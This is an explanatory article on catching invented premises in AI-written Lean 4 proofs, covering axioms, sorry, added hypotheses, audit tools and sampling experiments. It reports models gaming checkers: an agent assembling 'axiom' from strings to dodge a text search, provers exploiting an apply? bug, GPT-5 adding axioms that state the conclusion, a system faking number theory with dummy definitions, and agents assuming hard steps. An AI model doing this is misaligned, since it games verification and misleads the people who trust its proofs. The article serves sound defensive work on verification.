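# Detecting invented premises in model-written formal proofs by comparing samples

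## Formal proofs, premises and the ways a model can invent one

A formal proof is an argument written in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. The program that checks it is called a proof assistant. Several exist, including Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, but Coretto (2026) observes in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that the AI systems that write formal mathematics concentrate on Lean 4. These systems rely heavily on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. Language models can now produce more candidate proofs than anyone could write by hand. Lean rejects those with an invalid step, but it does not reject a proof merely because it rests on an assumption that nobody gave the model.

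A small theorem about natural numbers, adapted from *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), shows the parts of a Lean proof:

```lean
theorem le_chain (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The parentheses after the name introduce three numbers and two hypotheses, `hxy` and `hyz`, which the theorem assumes. The conclusion, that x is at most z + 1, stands just before `:=`, and the proof follows. The proof consists of tactics, commands that build the argument step by step. The first derives x ≤ z from the two hypotheses, and the second uses that to derive x ≤ z + 1. Lean compiles the tactics into a complete derivation, the proof term, and passes it to the kernel, a small program that only checks proof terms. Tactics can be elaborate and can have bugs, but according to Lean's manual this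 does not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces.

A premise is anything that a proof relies on but does not itself prove. The little proof has four: the two hypotheses and the library lemmas `Nat.le_trans` and `Nat.le_succ_of_le`. The intermediate claim `hxz` is not a premise, since the proof derives it. An assumption that a proof makes for the sake of argument and later discharges is not a premise either, as when one shows "if A then B" by assuming A and deriving B. An axiom is a premise that a file declares true without proof, and later proofs can use it exactly as they would use a theorem. Mathlib relies on three axioms. An invented premise is one that the model adds without a basis in either the problem or the trusted library.

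### A valid proof that the cat is red

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, put a toy problem about a cat into the prompts for their experiments, and a small variation on it shows the whole difficulty. A text states that the cat is blue and that whoever is blue is nice. Is the cat red? The text leaves this open. A model can close it with one extra line:

```lean
axiom obj  : Type
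axiom Cat  : obj
axiom Blue : obj → Prop
axiom Nice : obj → Prop
axiom Red  : obj → Prop

axiom T1 : Blue Cat                     -- given
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x   -- given
axiom R2 : ∀ x : obj, Nice x → Red x    -- invented

theorem cat_red : Red Cat := R2 Cat (R1 Cat T1)
```

The first five lines only declare that there are things, that the cat is one of them, and that things can be blue, nice or red. In the last line, `R1 Cat T1` applies the rule about blue things to the cat and yields a proof that the cat is nice. `R2` turns that into a proof that the cat is red. Each rule fits what it is applied to, so the kernel accepts the theorem. The kernel ignores the comments "given" and "invented" and doesn't receive the English text, so it treats `R2` the same way as `T1`.

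The kernel also doesn't check whether an axiom is plausible. According to *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's language manual, an axiom only has to be a well-formed statement, and Lean cannot check whether a new one is consistent with the rest. The chapter's example declares a false statement as an axiom and then proves that 2 = 5. So an invented premise can make "the cat is red" provable even if it doesn't mention redness. The line `axiom T2 : ¬ Blue Cat` contradicts `T1`, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

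Coretto writes, "What the kernel certifies is a conditional." For example, the kernel can certify that if the cat is blue, blue things are nice, and nice things are red, then the cat is red. This conditional is true, but it doesn't answer the question about the text.

Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish validity from faithfulness. A proof is valid if it passes Lean's kernel, and a formalization is faithful if its formal axioms preserve the meaning of the premises in the original text. The proof about the cat is valid, but its formalization is unfaithful. Deleting `R2` makes the formalization faithful, but then neither "the cat is red" nor its negation has a proof, which is the right outcome here. An invented premise is not necessarily false, since nice things may really be red. But a reader who hears only that Lean checked the proof will think the cat's colour follows from the text.

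Extra premises are one of several ways a formalization can be unfaithful. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, use the term "semantic hallucination" for any formalization that passes the checker but doesn't express the intended mathematics. In their smallest example, a model tries to formalize 3/2 = 1.5 but doesn't specify the type of number. Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, where division rounds down, and the file proves 3/2 = 1 instead. The same problem can arise in frontier research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under a smooth external force, and released a Lean formalization with it. Coretto reports an objection from Bastounis and colleagues that the Lean theorem establishes less than the paper claims. The dispute is about what the formal statement means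 and doesn't depend on a flaw in Lean's kernel.

### Where an invented premise can sit

The crudest way for a model to invent a premise is to cite a library lemma that sounds right but does not exist. In a case from *Construction-Verification* (2026), a model tried to finish an exercise on convex sets with a single call to `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which is not in the library. Lean gives an error for such a name, and these errors are very common. In *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs inside whole software-verification projects, the first error in about 49% of Gemini-3-Pro's failed attempts was an unknown name. Models also make this mistake when they only have to write statements. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026), unknown names account for between 34% (GPT-5.4) and 50% (o3) of failures on the benchmark ProofNet#.

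Those figures overstate how often models invent names, though. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) separates fabricated names from real theorems whose namespace (the prefix under which Lean files them) the model did not open. Both produce the same error, and the difference hardly matters here because neither proof compiles. Anand (2023) remarked in *hallucination*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, that it is easy to check whether a lemma of a given name exists. The real risk comes later, when a model responds to the error by stating the missing lemma itself and declaring it true.

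That gives a declared axiom, like `R2` in the cat file. The placeholder `sorry` is similar. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) describes it as a keyword that makes Lean treat something as already proven. People often use it to postpone a hard step. The proof then depends on a built-in axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. Lean prints a warning at the `sorry`, but according to Lean's guide to validating proofs, a theorem elsewhere that relies on the unfinished piece still gets check marks in the editor.

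Lau (2025), in *the danger of sorried instances*, shows how much a single placeholder can let a proof assume. He imagines a user who wants to show that any type with an addition has at most one element, and who writes `sorry` in place of the proof for now. Lean accepts everything after that line. But Lean drops the addition from the statement because nothing uses it, so the placeholder introduces the assumption that every type has at most one element, which implies that 2 = 5.

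A premise can also enter through the theorem's own parentheses:

```lean
theorem cat_red (h : ∀ x : obj, Nice x → Red x) : Red Cat :=
  h Cat (R1 Cat T1)
```

The axiom `R2` is gone, and the theorem now states explicitly that the cat is red if nice things are red. An axiom audit lists the axioms a finished proof depends on and compares them with an allowed list, so it will not show `h`, which is a hypothesis. The kernel accepts a theorem that assumes more than its source does. Any reader will notice the extra hypothesis in a theorem this short, but can easily miss it in a long list of technical conditions.

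However, a careful formalizer should often add a hypothesis that the source does not state. Coretto formalized five classical results of statistics and traced each condition back to the textbooks and papers it came from. Of the 32 conditions with mathematical content, the sources stated 22 and assumed another 9 without stating them; only one had no identifiable basis in them. He chose the five results himself, and AI tools prepared the classification for him to check, so the proportions can't be generalized to other proofs. Still, a rule such as "no hypothesis that the source does not state" would have rejected nine conditions that the mathematics needs.

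The hardest inventions to see are the ones inside definitions. Suppose the model drops both `R2` and `h`, and instead of declaring `Red` as a bare word defines it:

```lean
def Red (x : obj) : Prop := Nice x
```

Now `R1 Cat T1` proves that the cat is red without any additional axiom or hypothesis. Much the same can be done with a structure, which bundles some data with laws that the data must obey. *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean*, a set of university notes, defines a toy structure for addition. Its fields include the law that adding zero changes nothing, and any lemma about such structures may use that law without proving it. This is ordinary good practice, because anyone who claims that the natural numbers are an instance must then prove the laws. However, a model could define a structure of "worlds" with a field stating that nice things are red, prove its theorem for every such world, and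 never show that the text describes one.

In *New to Lean*, Meucci (2026) asked experienced users to review two projects that compiled with no `sorry` and no axioms of their own. One of the users, Martin Dvořák, unfolded the definitions in the first project's main theorem and found that it equated the list of primes from 2 to 29 with itself. The project was supposed to prove that a certain set attached to the icosahedron consists of those primes, but it defined the set by listing them. Another user, Kyle Miller, thought an AI had fooled Meucci, and said he often sees AI-written projects in which the comments describe deep results but the Lean code contains simple arithmetic.

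The kernel checks proofs, but a person still has to read the definitions. Yanahama and Sannai's tool therefore discards whatever a theorem uses only inside its proof and keeps the axioms and every definition that can change what the theorem means. For one main theorem about Brownian motion, it cut 227 declarations to 14. In a cryptography project made up largely of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%.

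### Library mathematics and reasoning from a text

How suspicious a new axiom is depends on the task. When a model proves theorems on top of Mathlib, almost no new axiom is legitimate. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people checking their own work, treats any user-defined axiom or use of `sorry` as a sign that the proof is incomplete. Developers include this rule in their prompts. The prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) bans `axiom`, `sorry` and several related keywords. The surrounding program also fixes the theorem statement in advance and accepts only the tactics that belong inside the proof, so the model cannot add a hypothesis to the theorem. The system in *AIProver* (2026) translates whole pieces of mathematics and writes its own lemmas, so its checklist must also rule out hypotheses on helper lemmas that are absent from the original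 proof.

There are exceptions. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) defended some uses of axioms, pointing to CombiBench, a benchmark that uses axioms to state some of its problems. StatLean, a statistics library that Coretto surveys, declares forty-four axioms, most of them standard results that it states without proof. A person can list such exceptions, and a program can then compare the list with the axioms a proof depends on.

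Kim and colleagues gave models short passages in English and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. No library defines the people and objects in such a passage, so the model has to make up the predicates, translate each sentence into an axiom, state the conclusion as a theorem and try to prove it or its negation. A ban on new axioms would therefore reject every answer, including the correct ones. An audit of the cat file would list eight axioms, of which five are vocabulary, two are faithful translations and one is invented, but they cannot be told apart by their form. Counting the axioms doesn't help either, because the model may split one sentence into several axioms or merge several sentences into one.

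Even a careful reader with the text at hand can be unsure whether a premise is invented. One passage in the same experiments states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The dataset labels this conclusion "true". Kim and colleagues point out that a proof needs a bridging rule, which says that whoever won the most medals at the place where an event was held won the most medals at that event. Strict and charitable readers will disagree about whether a model that adds this rule has invented a premise or understood the passage, and Lean cannot settle the question.

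One could give the model the same problem several times, with some randomness in its output, and compare the samples. This is already a common way to catch made-up facts in ordinary prose. A premise stated in the problem, such as that the cat is blue, should appear in every sample, while an invented one, such as a rule that nice things are red, may well be missing from the next. Does disagreement between samples reveal invented premises when no exact rule determines which premises a problem allows?

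## Checks to run before sampling

Comparing samples takes several model calls per problem and shows only how suspicious a premise is. An ordinary program can find some invented premises with certainty in a single proof. Five checks are worth running first, roughly in order of effort: compiling the file, searching its text for `sorry` and `axiom`, listing the axioms the finished theorem depends on, comparing the theorem with a locked copy of its statement, and reporting which hypotheses the proof uses.

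### Compiling the file and searching its text

Compilation catches nonexistent lemmas, type errors and invalid steps, but it doesn't catch everything. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, lists three problems that can remain after a proof compiles: `sorry`, unsound axioms, and theorems that the model has restated incorrectly.

A text search for the words `sorry` and `axiom` takes almost no time and would catch the rule `R2` in the cat file. But a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and those programs can create declarations. Xin and colleagues cite a submission to FormalQualBench, a benchmark from Math Inc, in which a coding agent joined the strings "ax" and "iom" during compilation and used the result to declare an axiom that proved the goal. The whole word "axiom" never appeared in the source.

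### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms cat_red` checks the compiled theorem instead of the source text. Lean looks up every declaration that the theorem's statement or proof term mentions, then every declaration those mention, and so on until nothing new appears, recording each axiom it finds. The output therefore includes axioms used several lemmas deep in an imported file, however they were declared, and leaves out axioms the theorem doesn't depend on.

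For a theorem built on Mathlib, the auditor checks that the proof uses only three permitted axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient type. Lean's manual lists seven standard axioms, so the allowed list should name these three rather than admit every standard axiom. The tactic `native_decide`, which settles a goal by running compiled code, relies on another of the seven, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) warns that this extends trust from the kernel to the whole compiler, where known bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

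Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much this check can matter. They ran `#print axioms` on every compiled proof from three small prover models on four benchmarks, two of competition mathematics and two of physics. Some of the proofs came from sampling whole proofs independently, others from a tree search that uses the compiler's verdict as a score. All had already passed a search for `sorry`. Two of the models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, produced no proof that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. The third, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, produced none on three of the benchmarks but many on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems:

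| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Resting on `sorryAx` | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

In the last row, the audit cuts the score from 44 problems to 25. The search produced more bad proofs than plain sampling, but at the larger budget the two methods' shares of bad proofs are nearly equal. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the bad proofs to the search. Each row comes from a single run.

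The cause was a tactic called `apply?`, which normally searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal. In a proof for Putnam problem B5 of 1997, the model wrote what looks like an ordinary induction, but with `apply?` as a last resort in case the other tactics failed on the inductive step. They did fail, and `apply?` inserted a placeholder without leaving the word `sorry` in the source. The axiom list gave it away:

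```text
'putnam_1997_b5' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

When Vamshi and Yang removed the fallback, the file no longer compiled. They used Lean 4.15.0, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. The 43% comes from one model that had learned one loophole in an old version of Lean, so it doesn't measure how often models invent premises in general. The result shows that a score based on compilation and a text search can be badly wrong.

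In another form of the same bug, Lean reported success but dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. `#print axioms` then has no theorem to examine, so an automated audit should count a missing theorem as a failure, not as an empty list of axioms.

It is worth auditing the problem file before giving it to a model, because the unwanted axiom is sometimes already there. If the file declares an axiom that states the goal, any model can "prove" the theorem by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five benchmarks in 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 come with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its hypotheses. All 199 findings about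 axioms were in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems. Most of the other findings are warnings about arithmetic, such as a division whose denominator might be zero, and some of these are false alarms. The totals also count a problem once for each version that contains it, so they aren't error rates.

### Assumptions that leave the axiom list clean

An axiom list does not show the invented rule once it becomes the hypothesis `h`, because Lean treats a theorem with a hypothesis as a function. The version with `h` in parentheses is the same as this one:

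```lean
theorem cat_red : (∀ x : obj, Nice x → Red x) → Red Cat :=
  fun h => h Cat (R1 Cat T1)
```

Given a proof `h` that nice things are red, the function returns a proof that the cat is red. `#print axioms` doesn't list `h` because it is the function's input, not a declaration in the file. The axiom list for the cat theorem gets shorter as the invention gets harder to notice. It has eight entries when `R2` is an axiom, seven when the same rule is a hypothesis, and six when the model defines "red" to mean "nice".

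The same thing happened on a large scale in the project that Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*. The theorem concerns a test in which a referee questions two separated provers who share quantum entanglement. The proof of MIP* = RE, a major result in quantum complexity theory, depends on this theorem. AI agents under human supervision wrote the entire Lean proof of the theorem, 126,367 lines, in 63 days.

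On 29 April 2026, 114 of the project's 283 target declarations were not fully formalized, even though only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`. Agents had often assumed hard steps instead of proving them. An early version of one lemma, which was supposed to construct a certain measurement, assumed that a measurement with the required properties existed. An early version of the main theorem took as input a bundle of data that included the theorem's own conclusion.

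Agents could also avoid proving a result by building it into a definition. The paper proves that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. In an early draft, an agent defined the sum as that matrix expression, which made the equation true by definition. Checking the axiom list doesn't catch this, because a complete proof of such a lemma gives a clean list.

Lu and colleagues had agents compare the statements with the paper and restore the intended ones, even where that meant putting a `sorry` back. The project improved, even though the number of placeholders rose from one to ten. They also added scanners that run on every proposed change. One flags any hypothesis that repeats the theorem's conclusion, and another looks for names that agents tended to give to unproved intermediate assumptions. When they later ran the second scanner on old versions of the project,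 it flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May and none from 11 May, the day it went into use.

Such scanners only find patterns that somebody has already noticed. Review agents that compared the code with the paper found other problems, including a theorem that assumed variance bounds that do not appear in the paper. Agents could also propose changes to the review instructions, so each review loaded them from a protected branch, which prevented an agent from softening the rules for its own submission. The list of allowed axioms needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit the list can make any axiom pass.

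### Comparing the theorem with a locked statement

An added hypothesis changes the theorem's statement, so a program can catch it by checking that the model proved exactly the statement it was given. Somebody writes that statement and its definitions in advance, in a file that the model cannot edit.

The comparison has to use Lean's internal form of the statement, because two different statements can look alike on the page. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines its own function `sqrt` that returns its input unchanged, then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. The file compiles and needs no axiom. AXLE's checking tool, `verify_proof`, rejects it because the `sqrt` in the proved theorem is not the square root in the locked theorem.

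Lu and colleagues exported the statement of their finished theorem, along with every definition it depends on, into a single file, `Challenge.lean`. The file imports only Mathlib and has a deliberate `sorry` in place of the proof. A tool called Comparator then checked that the project's proof establishes this statement without extra axioms. Outsiders can read this one file instead of the whole library.

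The locked statement itself then has to be checked. The theorem as printed in the original paper requires a sampling parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d is a bound on the degree. Lu and colleagues found that the proof needs k to be at least 400md and greater than zero. Locking the printed theorem would have ruled out their corrected version, even though its extra conditions were legitimate. Human supervisors decided such cases one by one, and one of the original paper's authors checked the final statement.

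A locked statement can also contain an impossible hypothesis. One problem in an early version of the benchmark CombiBench concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal version required that the word not repeat with any period smaller than N, mistakenly including zero. Every word trivially repeats with period zero, so no word satisfies the hypothesis, and anything can be proved from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues have a checker for contradictory hypotheses like this one, and it makes sense to run it on the locked file too.

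When a model translates an English passage, it writes the formal statement itself, so no statement is locked beforehand. One can make the model lock its translation before it starts the proof, but this also locks in any premise it invented while translating.

### What each tool takes on trust

Several tools combine these checks, and they differ in how much of the model's file they accept without checking. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes and bugs, from malicious ones, which include code meant only to get around the system. The distinction matters because a Lean file can insert a declaration directly into Lean's memory without the kernel checking it. A tool can defend against this by replaying the file, which means sending every declaration through the kernel again from a clean start.

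| Tool | Compares with a locked statement? | Replays the file? | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | Yes | No | The locked statement, and that every declaration went through the kernel |
| lean4checker | No | Yes | The model's own statement |
| Comparator | Yes | Yes | The locked statement |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | The locked statement |

Replaying alone would not expose `R2`, because the kernel accepts a properly declared axiom on replay too. A user of lean4checker still has to compare the axioms with an allowed list. In the forum discussion mentioned in the previous section, Rute referred to a proposal to build that comparison into lean4checker. He wanted a checking tool that does not rely on `#print axioms`, because the command is part of Lean's user interface and could have bugs.

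Xin and colleagues, who built AXLE, compared `verify_proof` with the two stricter alternatives, SafeVerify and Comparator, on 1,000 requests from their own users. The median time was 0.97 seconds for `verify_proof`, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for Comparator. `verify_proof` agreed with Comparator in all 938 cases where Comparator finished within ten minutes. It disagreed with SafeVerify in 7 of 999 cases, all because of how Lean names private helper lemmas. None of these cases involved a false proof.

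The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both tools rejected the proof in 880 of the 938 cases. Skipping the replay is harmful only if `verify_proof` accepts a proof that a replay would reject, and only the 58 accepted proofs could reveal such an error. Zero failures in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Xin and colleagues recommend a stricter tool for code from untrusted sources, which arguably includes a prover trained to get past a checker. `verify_proof` is fast enough to run on every sample, while Comparator is better kept for the few proofs that somebody intends to rely on. The Lean versions should match, because Axiom Math's *comparator*, a hosted form of the tool, supports only Lean 4.21.0, and a proof written for another version may fail there for reasons unrelated to its premises.

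All four tools also depend on the kernel being correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker for Lean 4, written separately from the official one. It can check all of Mathlib but runs 20% to 50% slower than the official checker. If the two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, but a second checker doesn't help with invented premises.

### Reporting which hypotheses the proof uses

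Without a locked statement, one can at least narrow down the hypotheses to review. Every hypothesis is a variable in the compiled proof, so a program can check whether the proof uses it. One can normally delete an unused hypothesis and keep the theorem. The proof of the cat theorem uses `h`, so `h` still needs review.

Automated tactics complicate this because they may use a hypothesis that a slightly different proof could do without. Deleting the hypothesis and recompiling is a stricter test, but a failure only means that this proof needs the hypothesis, since the theorem may have another proof that doesn't.

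Unused premises can also be a sign that a model invented one. Suppose a model adds the axiom that everything is red. The proof no longer needs the statement that the cat is blue or the rule that blue things are nice, and a report would list both as unused. Many problems include irrelevant information, so unused premises don't prove that the model invented anything, but they are a reason to check what the proof used instead.

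Existing tools supply parts of such a report. AXLE can list the declarations that a theorem depends on in its statement, in its compiled proof, and by name in its source text. Comparing the last two lists shows which lemmas a tactic added without their being named in the source. One of the checkers from Ammanamanchi and colleagues flags variables that are introduced in a theorem but never used again, which is often a sign of an incomplete translation.

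A usage report shows whether a proof uses a hypothesis, but not where the hypothesis came from. In a correct formalization of the cat problem, the proof that the cat is nice would use the given premise that the cat is blue. In the faulty one, the proof that the cat is red uses the invented rule `h`, and the report doesn't distinguish this rule from the given premise.

### Which inventions remain

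If the theorem statement is locked and trustworthy and only a short list of axioms is allowed, the exact checks catch nearly every kind of invented premise. Sampling therefore adds little when a model proves a fixed theorem on top of Mathlib. It is more useful when the model writes some of the premises itself, because three kinds of invented premise can then pass the exact checks.

One kind of premise to check is an axiom that looks like a translation, such as `R2` in the cat file. Another is an added hypothesis, which may be an invention or, like the condition on k, a repair that the mathematics needs. The third is an assumption inside a definition or a structure. Any method must unfold the definitions before comparing samples to find this third kind, because otherwise a sample that defines "red" as "nice" may have the same visible premises as a faithful one.

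Finding these requires some judgment about meaning. The most direct approach is to show a language model the problem and its formalization and ask whether they match. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems whose errors they already knew, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. That is about three false alarms for every real error, so a person would still have to check most of its flags. The model did better on missing or extra conditions than on mistranslations. The problems came largely from known faulty cases, so the figures don't show how well the method would work on ordinary output.

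## How often models invent premises, and when

When a model translates an English text into Lean, it writes its own axioms, and no list of allowed axioms can separate the legitimate ones from the rest. Kim and colleagues seem to have made the most direct count of how often models misuse this freedom. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, on 303 problems in first-order logic, the logic of statements about "all" and "some". Of these, 203 came from FOLIO, a dataset of short English passages, each with a conclusion to judge. FOLIO labels 72 of these conclusions true, 62 false and 69 uncertain. The other 100 problems came from Multi-LogiEval and have yes-or-no answers that take three to five steps of inference to reach.

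Each model did three runs on each problem in every set-up, at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 1.0 the model picks each piece of text with the probability it assigns to that piece. If Lean rejected a file, the model received feedback and tried again, up to three attempts per run.

In single-pass generation, the model writes the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In the two-stage pipeline, the first call writes the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The second call receives that file and must replace `sorry` with a proof. Its prompt forbids changing the axioms or the theorem, but the call returns a complete new file, so nothing besides the prompt prevents such changes.

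### Single-pass generation

Kim and colleagues tested whether models would write unfaithful premises to get a proof past Lean, which they call formalization gaming. In one prompt, they asked only for a translation and a proof. In another, they told the model which answer to prove. In a third, they added a note that the problem was particularly hard and that a literal translation might not be enough, which comes close to inviting the model to cheat.

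In Kim and colleagues' tests, the models mostly did not invent premises. Between 87% and 99% of their files compiled, but when a prompt demanded a proof of the wrong answer, the models tended to report failure. When they answered true or false, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues examined the wrong answers, and the problems where a model had proved both answers, and found no evidence of systematic gaming.

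A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the axioms with the original text for 124 wrong answers and called 29 of the formalizations unfaithful. At least 16 of these had an invented premise: 11 added common knowledge that the text doesn't state, 3 added something with no basis, and 2 added the conclusion itself. The note about literal translation seems to have increased unfaithful errors. There were 8 with prompts that only named the answer to prove and 17 with prompts that included the note, while faithful errors stayed at 32.

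These numbers are small and cover only wrong answers. A model can also reach the right answer from an invented premise, so the single-pass results don't show how often models invent premises.

### Comparing the two stages

The two-stage pipeline makes invented axioms much easier to count, because the first stage leaves a record of the premises before any proof exists. Suppose the first stage translates the cat problem faithfully and the second stage can't prove that the cat is red. Leaving out the vocabulary, the two files might look like this:

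```lean
-- after the first stage
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
theorem goal : Red Cat := sorry

-- after the second stage
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
axiom h  : Red Cat
theorem goal : Red Cat := h
```

A program compares the two lists of axioms and reports `h`, without interpreting the English text or drawing a second sample. Each model had 909 runs, three on each of 303 problems. GPT-5 added axioms in this way in 107 of them, or about 12% (73 on FOLIO and 34 on Multi-LogiEval), and DeepSeek-R1 did so in one. GPT-5 also replaced the theorem with its negation 26 times, but Kim and colleagues don't treat that as fabrication. The first stage has to write the theorem before its truth is established, so the second stage may only be correcting the direction.

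Two of the 107 cases came from problems with errors in the dataset. The judge model sorted the other 105:

| What the added axiom does | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States the conclusion itself | 59 | 56% |
| Adds common knowledge that the text doesn't state | 17 | 16% |
| Adds a claim with no basis in the text or in common knowledge | 13 | 12% |
| Contradicts the other axioms | 12 | 11% |
| Mistranslates something in the text | 2 | 2% |
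| Is faithful after all | 2 | 2% |

More than half of these cases are crude. A program could catch most axioms that state the conclusion by checking whether any single axiom proves the goal on its own, and it could also search for contradictions among the axioms. The 30 cases in the second and third rows are harder to detect. They resemble the rule that nice things are red, and without a first-stage file to compare against, someone has to decide whether the text supports them.

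### What happens before an invention

GPT-5 rarely forced a proof when it wrote everything in one pass. The 107 cases in the two-stage pipeline are probably due in large part to the task. On FOLIO, 131 of the 203 conclusions are false or uncertain, and apart from a few problems with contradictory premises, no faithful set of axioms will prove them. The second stage still receives each one as a theorem with a missing proof. It is allowed to answer "Uncertain", but the prompt also calls for complete code with a valid proof. In a single pass, the model can revise its translation or leave out the theorem, and the prompt includes an example that leaves it out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline may induce unfaithfulness because the second stage cannot return to the first. The 12% rate is therefore specific to this pipeline and a poor guide to how often GPT-5 invents premises elsewhere.

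The timing fits this explanation. On problems where GPT-5 invented an axiom in some runs but not others, runs with an invention averaged 2.06 second-stage attempts, and runs without one averaged 1.31. The model often seems to try a proof without an invented axiom first, get an error from Lean, and add the axiom on the next attempt. The averages don't show how often this happens, because an average near two could mean that nearly every invention came on the second attempt, or that half came on the first and half on the third.

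A similar thing happened in a much larger project. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof needs deep algebraic number theory, and Mathlib has almost none of it. The rules banned new axioms but allowed an explicit `sorry`. The system used neither and faked the number theory, with a dummy record in place of a number field and placeholder values for the key step. The file compiled and passed the automatic checks, but the system later got stuck because the geometric part of the argument needed real objects that the dummy record couldn't supply.

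In both projects, models tended to invent premises where a proof without them was missing or hard to find. It makes sense to record how many attempts each sample took and which errors came before the final version, because this history is a useful warning sign that the final file alone doesn't preserve.

The ban on axioms in *LeanMarathon* also changed where the invented premise appeared. When GPT-5 could add an axiom, a program found it by comparing two lists. With axioms forbidden, the false content went into a definition, where the same program would miss it.

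### The same problem in three runs

A method that compares samples depends on whether a model that invents a premise in one run does so again in the next, rather than on the overall rate. GPT-5 added an axiom at least once on 88 problems, and on 73 of them it did so in only some runs.

Kim and colleagues don't say on how many problems it happened in all three runs, but simple arithmetic on their totals gives an upper limit. Assume that each of the 105 cases is one run. The 73 mixed problems account for at least 73 cases, which leaves at most 32 for the other 15 problems. If n of those 15 had an invention in all three runs, they account for 3n cases, and the remaining 15 − n problems need at least one each:

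3n + (15 − n) ≤ 32

The 105 cases of invented premises were spread over 88 problems, and most of those problems had only one. Counting one case for each problem leaves 17, so at most 17 problems had two or more cases and at least 71 had exactly one. At most 8 problems had three or more, because each of those accounts for at least two of the remaining 17 cases.

Failed runs complicate this. If all 15 unmixed problems had three usable runs, each with an invention, they would account for 45 cases. Only 32 are available, so at least 7 of these problems must have had at least one failed run. That is plausible, since in an average run Lean accepted GPT-5's second-stage file for only about 164 of the 203 FOLIO problems. A problem with one invention and two failed runs would count as unmixed, even though we don't know what the failed runs would have produced. If some failed files contained invented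 axioms that were never counted, the number of problems with an invention in every run could be higher than 8. The code and data are public, so it should be possible to get an exact count from the individual runs.

The inventions show surprisingly little clustering on a few difficult problems. If the 105 cases had fallen at random among the 909 runs, about 93 problems would have had at least one, and probably no more than one problem would have had three. In fact, 88 problems had at least one. GPT-5 seems to have invented axioms occasionally, on many different problems.

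This is encouraging for sampling, since comparing runs should reveal an axiom that appears in only one of the three. But the figures record only whether a run added an axiom, and a detector has to compare what the axioms mean. Two runs may add different axioms to the same problem, and a run that adds none may have included another run's axiom as an assumption in its first-stage translation. The figures also don't separate crude inventions from subtle ones. If the 59 axioms that restate the conclusion appear in some runs but not others, while the 30 harder ones tend to recur, sampling would work best on the cases that a simpler check already catches.

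Each run also included a new first-stage translation, which may account for part of the variation, since some translations of the premises may allow a proof that others don't. A developer who fixes one translation and samples only the second stage might see the same invention far more often, but these experiments don't test that.

### Stable answers and unstable premises

The first stage varied a good deal. Kim and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same final answer in all three runs:

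| Model and dataset | Single pass, plain prompt | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | 93.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | 92.1% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | 83.0% | 64.6% |

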